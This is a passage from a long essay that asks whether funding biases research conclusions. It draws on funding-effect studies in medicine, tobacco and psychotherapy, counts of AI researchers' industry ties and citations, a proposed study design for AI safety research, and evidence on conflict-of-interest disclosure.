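METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports are too few to show whether an evaluator's ties affect its judgement. The objection's second premise, that a stake tends to bias conclusions, can be tested only across many studies, which medicine has. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared thousands of company-funded trials with trials funded in other ways to look for a funding effect, a difference between the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same question.

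### How researchers measure a funding effect

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a typical method for studying how industry funding affects medical research. Researchers pick a class of drugs or a branch of medicine, collect the trials, and sort them by who paid for them. Most trial reports include this information. The researchers then compare how often each group of trials favored the product.

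Researchers who study the effects of funding may be biased themselves. Someone who expects soft-drink companies to distort research could easily read a sponsored paper's cautious conclusion as favourable to the sponsor. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues guarded against this in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007), which examined articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of them rated each conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable without knowing the article's title, journal, authors or funders. A third, who worked for an American consumer group, classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. The team also recorded whether each sponsor stood to gain from a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion, since a dairy association might welcome a finding that soft drinks are unhealthy.

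Studies of this kind report their results as a relative risk or an odds ratio. The relative risk (or risk ratio) is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable conclusion divided by the share of independent studies with one. The odds ratio is the same calculation using odds instead of shares, where the odds are the number of favourable studies for each study that isn't favourable.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.34 times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of independent studies of a drug reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored studies would (60% × 1.34). The odds would rise from 1.5 to 1 (60/40) to about 4.1 to 1 (80.4/19.6), an odds ratio of 2.7. That sounds much worse than a relative risk of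 1.34, but both ratios describe the same gap of 20 percentage points.

In this example, 60 of every 80 favourable conclusions from sponsored studies would have been favourable anyway, so about one in four is surplus. That fraction depends only on the relative risk, so it would be the same if 40% of independent studies were favourable. But the relative risk can't be 1.34 everywhere, because if more than 75% of independent studies were favourable, the figure for sponsored studies would be above 100%.

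Even specialists confuse odds ratios with ratios of probabilities. Lesser and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.61, then wrote that industry-funded articles were "four to eight times more likely" to favour their sponsors. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, a study of research on language software, repeated the figure as "7x more likely". If 60% of independent articles were favourable, seven times that share would be an impossible 420%, whereas an odds ratio of 7.61 would mean that about 92% of industry-funded articles were favourable.

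### Drugs, drinks and second-hand smoke

The Cochrane review includes 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials. Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 edition in August 2026. That edition's searches stop in 2015, so it doesn't cover the past decade. The figure of 1.34 comes from 29 of the papers and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.51. If 60% of the trials without industry sponsorship reached favorable conclusions, that interval implies that between 71% and 91% of the sponsored trials would. Cochrane rates this evidence as low quality. It has more confidence in the effect of sponsorship on the trials' efficacy results, where the relative risk is 1.27, than in the effect on their conclusions.

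The review contains almost no evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how favourably sponsored and independent studies reported side effects, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore report favourable results on harms a third less often than independent ones, or nearly three times as often. AI safety research is mostly about harms, so the best-known number in this literature concerns a different kind of question from the one most AI safety research asks.

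The effect doesn't appear in every branch of medicine either. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) found no evidence that industry-funded trials in intensive care gave more favourable results.

Nutrition has fewer studies and larger apparent effects. Lesser and colleagues collected 206 articles published from 1999 to 2003, of which only 111 declared a funder. They compared the 24 funded entirely by industry with the 52 that had no industry money, excluding those with mixed funding. Katan (2007), *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary published alongside the study, reports that none of the 16 industry-funded experiments reached an unfavourable conclusion, while seven of the other 19 did.

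These numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio of 7.61 runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The articles covered only three kinds of drink and varied so much that the team couldn't compare their quality. A later study also casts doubt on the comparison group in this field. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that papers reporting no funding at all had more statistically significant main findings than industry-funded papers. This doesn't contradict Lesser and colleagues, because a significant finding can be unfavorable to a product, but it suggests that researchers without a sponsor have their own reasons to find significant results.

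The largest effect comes from research on tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors, who did not know who had written the reviews or what the study was testing, rated their quality. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that called passive smoking harmless. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, an author's tie to the industry was the only factor still associated with finding no harm (odds ratio 88.4, confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

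The table compares that figure with two others. The row on heavily cited trials comes from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which compared trials funded by industry alone with trials funded by industry and others. For passive smoking, the shares are those that best fit the published counts and odds ratio.

| Studies | Industry-funded or affiliated, pro-industry conclusion | Comparison group, same conclusion | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
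|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's ratio, if 60% of independent studies are favourable | 80% | 60% | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| Heavily cited trials | 92% | 80% | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| Reviews of passive smoking | About 94% | About 13% | About 7 | 88 |

Tobacco companies were unusually determined sponsors. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both the smoking study and the Cochrane review, has described their methods using millions of internal documents released through lawsuits. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how company lawyers selected projects and screened scientific reports so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain them. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London record a Philip Morris plan to set up teams of scientists around the world who would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive".

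Some of the 29 reviewers may therefore have believed that passive smoking was harmless before the industry found them. The odds ratio can't distinguish reviewers who were persuaded by the money from those the industry selected for views they already held, as drug companies selected the heart researchers in Holman and Bruner's history. Readers of the reviews got the same conclusions either way. But it would be a mistake to expect an effect this large in AI safety, where no comparable documents have shown funders or their lawyers designing studies to reach a chosen answer.

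### Why sound methods don't close the gap

Sponsored studies do not appear to be worse designed than independent ones. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Bero likewise reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods.

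Part of the problem is how authors describe their results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a relative risk of 0.83. If they matched in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. A reader can correct for this by relying on the reported numbers and ignoring the stated conclusions.

The gap could also be innocent if companies pay to test drugs that are likely to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this possibility by examining trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 comparisons that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three with other funding.

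Oostrom repeated this kind of comparison across double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 49% larger when its maker was involved (0.52 standard deviations rather than 0.35). Its chance of being the most effective treatment in the trial rose from 39% to 67%. The drugs were identical, so companies' skill at choosing which drugs to test can't explain the difference. Oostrom did find that companies test better drugs and choose weaker ones to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, like most of those that Cochrane pooled, may combine all these effects.

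Differences in dose, length of trial or type of patient explained little of the effect. Most of it arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits were changing at the time, and sponsors may have designed their trials differently in unrecorded ways, so selective publication may not be the full explanation.

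*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022) reports trial outcomes for four newer antidepressants, based on the American drug regulator's reviews. Of 30 trials, 15 had negative outcomes. Six of those 15 were never published, and published papers misreported two more as positive. If journals published all 15 positive trials, a doctor who read every published trial would find 17 successes in 24 (71%), although the true rate was 50%. For older antidepressants, journals had reported only 11% of negative trials as negative, compared with 47% for the newer drugs.

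A reviewer with a checklist can't detect this, because each published trial might be excellent even though the collection as a whole is biased. Sponsors can also influence a collection by choosing which questions it studies. Tobacco companies' law firms paid for research into how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. Some of that work could have been sound and still drawn attention away from cigarettes.

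### Therapists who test their own therapy

Lesser and colleagues expected the reply that every scientist is biased about something. They argued that personal biases tend to cancel out in the long run, because one researcher can make a career from a theory and another from refuting it. They said financial interests, however, push in the same direction year after year. If they are right, a researcher's stake in a belief should be much less of a worry than a financial stake.

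Psychotherapy is a useful comparison because the people who run trials of a therapy have often invented it, trained in it or argued for it. Psychologists call this researcher allegiance. Usually no company owns the treatment, although the inventor of a successful therapy can still earn money from books and training.

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013). They found an average correlation of 0.26, which they call moderate, between investigators' allegiance to a therapy and the size of its effect. If supporters of a therapy ran half of its trials and half of all the trials went well, a correlation of 0.26 would mean success in 63% of the supporters' trials and 37% of the rest.

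Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a far larger figure, from a 1999 study by Lester Luborsky and his colleagues in which allegiance accounted for 69% of the variation in outcomes, and say that later work has corroborated it. The pooled correlation supports the direction of that finding but not its size, because a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation (0.262²).

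It isn't clear that researchers' allegiance to a therapy causes the better results. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder and colleagues, 2012) sets out the main objection, that causation may run the other way. A psychologist who has watched a therapy help patients has good reason to favour it, and would get good results in a fair trial. Supporters may also deliver their own therapy more skilfully, in which case the benefit is real but patients elsewhere may not get it. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* urges readers to distinguish a possible confound, meaning something that merely accompanies the result, from a proven cause.

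Oostrom's approach would help here too. If supporters of two rival therapies each ran the same comparison and each found their own therapy to be better, the therapies' merits couldn't explain both results. But therapists always know which therapy they are giving, so the treatment can't be concealed from them as it can in a drug trial with a placebo.

Munder and colleagues also found that the size of the allegiance effect varied with the meta-analysts' own belief in it. According to *allegiance effects* (2016), a post on a blog about philosophy and clinical psychology, believers were more likely to find evidence for it. The same could be true of research on funding. Bero's chapter on tobacco acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society, which was unlikely to welcome a finding that the industry's science was sound. This is a good reason to prefer studies in which the people rating the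 conclusions don't know who funded the work. The same bias could affect critics of AI safety research who already expect to find that money has corrupted it.

The evidence from psychotherapy is a reason to take belief stakes seriously, but it doesn't refute the argument that they cancel out. Psychotherapy has rival schools, so a reader can compare a trial by supporters of one therapy with a trial by supporters of another. AI safety may have fewer such rivals on some questions, such as scheming, and on those questions the biases would add up.

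### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

A company that pays for a test of its own model before release is in much the same position as a drug maker. It has a product to sell and usually wants it to pass. It can also choose the questions and decide what to publish, and in medicine those choices did more damage than poor methods did.

The interests of AI safety's philanthropists are harder to identify. Oostrom focused on financial incentives partly because they can be tied to a particular drug more directly than academic or government incentives can. Lesser and colleagues could account for a dairy association's funding of a soft drink study because the association's interest was clear. But if a Coefficient Giving grantee reported that Claude is dangerous, the finding might lower the value of the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit, while strengthening the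 case for the safety research they have funded for years. A researcher measuring a funding effect would have to decide whether to count that report as favourable to the funder.

Mixing funders who want opposite things could also hide a bias completely. Suppose independent evaluators rate 60% of models as safe, those whose funders want reassurance rate 80% as safe, and those whose funders want alarm rate 40% as safe. A study that combined equal numbers of the last two groups would get an average of 60% and report no funding effect, although every funder had influenced the results. To avoid this, the researchers would need to write down, before they look at any findings, which way they expect each funder to lean.

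AI companies' tests also lack some of the things that made the medical studies possible:

- **A full list of tests.** Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because a regulator had reviewed them. Outsiders have no comparable list of the tests that an AI company has run and not published.
- **An independent comparison.** Anyone with patients and a budget can run another trial of Prozac, but not another test of an unreleased model.
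- **Time.** Oostrom's antidepressant trials span more than 35 years. An AI model may be out of date within months, before a second team has studied it.
- **Conclusions that are easy to classify.** Lesser and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable only if nothing in it cast the product in a negative light. They might well have classed METR's "very low but not negligible" as neutral.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems once a model is public. Epoch's retest of o3 resembled one half of an Oostrom pair, although it used different questions from OpenAI's test and probably a different amount of computing power. Producing a number like Cochrane's for AI would take many such pairs, with the same questions and settings.

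A donor who owns no shares and sincerely fears AI is more like the psychotherapists, or the health campaigners who opposed tobacco, than the drug companies. Bero says public health groups are likely to emphasise harm when they describe a risk, just as industry groups are likely to play it down. The campaigners had a stake in their belief that passive smoking was harmful, and they were right. A large European study published in 1998 reported that the non-smoking husbands and wives of smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer.

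## What has been measured in AI research

AI safety research doesn't seem to have a figure like Cochrane's. Several teams have measured how many AI researchers have ties to technology companies, which subjects those companies study, and whose papers other researchers cite. The results help test the charge of crowding out and the objection's first premise, that the overseers have a stake. They are much weaker evidence on whether a stake biases conclusions, because the teams did not record what each paper concluded.

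### Ties to technology companies

The best-known count, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), predates ChatGPT. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to any financial tie, such as a company-funded doctorate or a past job, including an internship. They looked separately at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

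| Professors | Type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | Grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | Grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All computer science | Any | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
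| Working on AI | Any | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Published on AI ethics | Any | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The percentages people usually quote exclude professors whose websites gave too little information. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an article about corporate influence on AI research, repeats the 88% and 97% figures as though they covered all the professors. If none of the 16 ethics professors with sparse websites had a tie, the 97% would fall to 65%, still a clear majority.

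Professors who had written on ethics were no more likely than AI professors in general to have received a company grant. This counts against the suspicion that companies singled out ethicists for funding, although the numbers are small. Under the wider definition, an internship twenty years ago counts the same as last year's salary. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove the companies intended to influence anyone, but they think money and repeated contact can influence researchers without any such intention.

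Affiliations are easier to count than grants, because authors list them on their papers. Bosten and Kleinberg collected 58,687 papers on language processing published from 2000 to 2024. At least one author worked for a company in 28% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Company staff wrote fewer than 3% of the papers on their own, so most of the papers with company authors were collaborations. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work.

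Even this simpler count varies between surveys. Bosten and Kleinberg put the share for 2022 at 36%. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) gives 13.3% for the same year, a figure taken from an earlier survey of much the same archive. The earlier survey probably identified fewer companies.

Researchers can also depend on companies without working for them or taking their money. Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference, 50 of them by authors with only university or government affiliations. Forty-three of those 50 used a model already trained on large amounts of text, and companies had made nearly all such models. A professor with no company grants may therefore still need a company's product to do publishable work, though the team does not regard this as proof that companies control the research.

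Researchers don't always disclose their company ties in their papers, even when public records show them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, and searched public records for their authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. The articles were not about AI, but three of the four companies are also major AI developers. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period, but readers could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

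The most common tie was an earlier collaboration with a company employee, which many scientists might not consider a conflict. Yet the team probably undercounted financial ties. It compared public records with journal editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers disclose ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for the university centre to which two of them belong.

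Hidden ties would make a funding effect harder to detect. Suppose 80% of company-linked papers and 60% of independent ones reach favourable conclusions. If 42% of the papers that look independent have company ties, about 68% of all the papers that look independent will be favourable. A researcher who trusted the authors' declarations would then find a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

### Whose papers other researchers cite

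A company can influence a field by funding widely read papers, even if it never affects their conclusions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and sorted them by the funders named in their acknowledgements. Companies had helped to fund 10% of the papers, public or nonprofit bodies alone had funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

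In the study, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The industry-funded group had an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of its papers from a five-year period had at least 570 citations each. To count as highly cited, a paper therefore needed at least 570 citations if it was industry-funded, 893 if it had other funding, and 380 if it was unfunded.

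Dividing the index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose one group has 1,000 papers and another has 4,000, and in both groups 10% of papers have at least 100 citations and 5% have at least 200. The smaller group's index is 100, or 10% of its papers, while the larger group's is 200, or 5%. In the real study, 4,801 papers had company funding and 25,190 had only other funders, so part of the gap between 12% and 4% comes from the method.

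Medians don't have this problem, and the median is still highest for industry-funded papers, at 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

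Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, by about two percentage points relative to the average. Papers with other funding or none cited their own group even more disproportionately, so the industry-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups on this measure, although the study's title mentions "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

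Companies may collect citations because they make widely used tools. Researchers who cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular library for building AI systems, need not agree with Meta about anything. Aitken and colleagues examined a stricter kind of citation, to the models, datasets and earlier results on which a paper depended. Companies had produced more than half of those dating from 2022. Using the 13.3% baseline, Aitken and colleagues call this over three times the expected rate. If Bosten and Kleinberg's 36% is closer to the truth, a share just over half would be only about 1.4 times the expected rate.

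### What companies study and what they neglect

A funder has an agenda effect when it influences which questions researchers study, as distinct from the answers they find. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and kept those whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "testing". An OpenAI model then selected the 1,178 papers it judged to be about safety or reliability and sorted each into one of eight categories. The study does not report that people checked the model's decisions.

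Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities. (Totals elsewhere in the study would make the figures 20% and 14%.) This counts against the claim that companies ignore safety, but the category is broad. Companies concentrated on alignment and model testing, which mostly happen before release. Universities produced nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias.

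Strauss and colleagues searched separately for subjects that matter once a product is in use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. The table converts their counts into rates. The counts credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
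| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Errors and invented facts | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The companies published about a third as often as universities on misinformation, but twice as often on errors and invented facts, which annoy paying customers. The two groups published at almost the same rate on flattery, persuasion and addiction, because hardly anyone was studying them. If these subjects are as dangerous as the study suggests, company money can't be the only reason researchers neglected them.

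These counts are rough because they come from keywords. A paper could count as medical because its abstract mentioned a hospital, and the OpenAI model classed only 26% of the medical papers as safety research. Many of the others probably applied AI to medicine without examining its dangers. Companies may also study how people use their products without publishing the results. The comparison therefore shows only what companies added to public knowledge, which may be much less than they know.

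Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk for the companies' choices. Their data can't separate the two, because they sorted papers by where the researchers worked, not by who funded the work. For example, a Berkeley laboratory that depended on grants from Coefficient Giving would count as a university. Strauss and colleagues also belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to share more data about how people use AI, and a finding that outsiders lack such data supports that aim. But the pattern matters whatever its cause, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

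Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar imbalance in research on social media. They grouped articles into five subjects by their shared references. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That focus suits a company that would rather blame its users than its platform. But the data can't show whether companies changed what researchers wanted to study or supported researchers who already preferred to study users.

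### Developers' tests and outsiders' tests

Comparing tests of the same model comes closer to measuring bias, because only the tester changes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected reports by developers and outsiders on the social effects of AI models, to find gaps in what each side covers. Of the 248 post-release sources, 211 came from outsiders, 17 from developers reporting only on their own models, and 20 from developers reporting on both their own models and other companies'. Some of the study's authors disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, and the team applied the same procedure to all of them.

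Outsiders produced 85% of these sources, but anyone can test a model once it is on sale. The share doesn't measure outside testing before release, when outsiders need the developer's permission. The study also labels a developer's results for another company's model as "third-party", although a competitor has an interest in making that model look bad.

The 20 mixed reports could be useful for that reason. If two companies each test both their own model and the other's, and each finds its own better, then at least one company's tests were unfair or the two sets of tests measured different things. A researcher could collect such pairs and check how often the tester's own model did better, as Oostrom did with antidepressants. Unlike testing models before release, this would not require anyone's permission.

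The researcher would need to make sure that everyone had tested the same version of a model. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark, then released a different version. An outside organisation scored the model, but the score may not have applied to the version customers received.

### How to measure what the papers conclude

None of these studies sorts the conclusions of AI safety papers by funder, and no other well-known study seems to do so. Bosten and Kleinberg leave for future work whether authors with company ties present their findings differently. Bak-Coleman and colleagues likewise call for closer study of bias in findings. Researchers can assess papers for their attitude to AI. Hiscott cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology. That suggests AI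 researchers in general pay little attention to harm, but the study was not about safety papers.

Researchers can reach different conclusions from similar numbers without being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta. In a study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted benefits with p-values below 0.1, although the usual limit is 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one found if there were no effect. When Meta and outside academics studied possible harms around the 2020 American election, they used a stricter method that corrects for making many comparisons.

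One of the election studies found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.076 after, so the researchers did not treat the result as significant. It would have counted as significant by the standard used in the well-being study. Someone who read only the conclusions would not notice this difference. Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, and two examples don't prove that Meta deliberately used different standards.

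A study that tested the henhouse objection properly could go like this:

1. Researchers would collect groups of papers that asked the same question about the same model, or similar ones, at about the same time. One question might be whether a model behaves differently when it knows that someone is testing it.
2. One team would sort the papers by funder, using CVs and grant records as well as the authors' declarations. It would separate AI companies, donors who fear AI or own shares in it, and funders with neither interest.
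3. A second team would read copies without the names of authors, funders and developers. Two people would independently rate each paper as reassuring, alarming or neither. They would rate its results separately from its conclusions, and would record its statistical thresholds.
4. The readers would then guess who had funded each paper. If they usually guessed correctly, the attempt to hide the funder would have failed.

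Before anyone matched the ratings to the funders, the researchers would register what each version of the objection predicts.

| Version | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Company-funded papers are more reassuring about the company's own models than independent papers on the same question | They are equally reassuring, or less so |
| Exaggeration | Papers funded by worried donors are more alarming, and their results shrink when outsiders repeat the work | Outsiders find effects just as large |
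| Crowding out | Worried donors and companies fund a smaller share of work on present harms than other funders do | The shares are similar whoever pays |
| Both leniency and exaggeration | Company-funded papers are reassuring about present products and alarming about future systems | They lean the same way on both, or not at all |

Testing the crowding-out prediction would require a different sample. Matching papers by question removes any difference in which questions the funders chose, so researchers would have to count how many papers address each question before matching them. They would also have to put donors who both fear AI and own AI shares in a separate group.

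The study would also have to be large. If 60% of independent papers and 75% of company-funded ones were reassuring, the researchers would need about 152 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. They would need 82 per group for a gap as large as the one in the Cochrane example, 60% against 80%, and almost 1,500 per group for a gap of five points.

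Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety papers with an author at one of the five companies. A sample of 152 would be 40% of them, and each would need a matching independent paper on the same question. Many subjects probably have no such paper, although companies and universities have published more since March 2025.

Papers by the same team also provide less information than the same number of papers by separate teams. If each team wrote four papers, and the conclusions within a team had a correlation of 0.3, the number of papers needed in each group would rise by a factor of 1.9 (1 + 3 × 0.3), from 152 to about 289. On subjects such as scheming, where a small set of authors writes most of the papers, there may be too few independent teams for any sample to be large enough.

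Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether money had changed anyone's mind. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following individual authors before and after they join a company. Suppose 60% of a group's papers were reassuring before its members joined and 75% were afterwards, while the papers of similar researchers who stayed at universities did not change. That would suggest the job had influenced them. If 75% of their papers had been reassuring all along, it would be more likely that the company had hired people who already agreed with it. Researchers who leave a company could be used for the reverse test, if the terms on which they left allowed them to publish what they thought.

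## Rules meant to separate money from findings

Journals, evaluators and lawmakers have begun to write rules about conflicts of interest in AI research before anyone has measured how strongly money affects its conclusions. Most of these rules start with disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, whatever else it contains.

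### Disclosure and its side effects

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their ties to industry. They say in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) that technology companies now fund much AI ethics research through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting, and that philosophy has almost no norms about disclosing such ties. O'Connor told Science that there had been "much, much more connection" in the last five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). About 170 people had signed the letter by the time the two explained their reasons on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

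The letter, which Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) quotes at length, calls for authors to declare grants, salaries and shares, as well as unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Such a rule would cover METR's free tokens and a marriage like Karnofsky's, but not necessarily a donor's investments. An author funded by Coefficient Giving would have to name it, but readers would have to find out for themselves that its main donors had moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.

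Few of the letter's critics object to disclosure itself. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, said he would be happy for readers to know about that work, but asked whether journals might later refuse to review papers by people like him. Callender answered that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is sometimes justified, as with tobacco. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden, because he could probably never work out who had paid for all his conference trips in the last 20 years. He added that similar reasoning could justify making authors disclose their religion and politics. O'Connor replied that industry is different because a company often has a dangerous product to protect and pushes research in one direction. Lin pointed out that the journal Science already asks authors to declare relevant personal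 beliefs, including political and religious ones.

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Victor Kumar says he thinks the letter addresses the smaller problem. He accepts that a philosopher's funding can matter even though readers can check the argument, because a funded author may discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences. But he says most academic work on AI ethics is already hostile to the technology, partly because journals prefer papers that find something wrong with it. Disclosure does little about a bias that readers share. Callender replied that a small amount of biased work can have a large effect, and gave the example of the handful of scientists who spread doubt about climate change. Kumar's essay ends by disclosing that a grant from the John Templeton Foundation helped pay for it.

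Disclosure can help researchers who study funding effects, as well as a paper's immediate readers. In the United States, the Sunshine Act created a public register of drug companies' gifts to doctors. In work that Ciurria (2025) quotes, researchers matched the gifts to prescriptions and found that even a meal worth less than $20 was associated with more prescriptions for the company's drugs. A similar register for AI researchers would make it much easier to measure a funding effect. But the register would have to be complete, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors in social media research often leave out ties when nobody checks. A contract can also forbid disclosure, as Epoch's did for FrontierMath. A journal could refuse papers from authors bound by such contracts, but it has no power over an evaluation that a company publishes itself.

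Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. They divided 147 Carnegie Mellon University students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and received one adviser's written suggestion of its value.

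The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, the estimator saw a note about this incentive in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
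|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators trusted the suggestions less, but the gap between suggestion and answer grew by only about $2.50. Their average answer in the last column is almost exactly right by coincidence, because the inflated advice offset students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual answers were more scattered and further from the truth. The differences in earnings between the last two columns narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

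Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, explored both mechanisms in later experiments. The dissertation also describes a test with 261 people and four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

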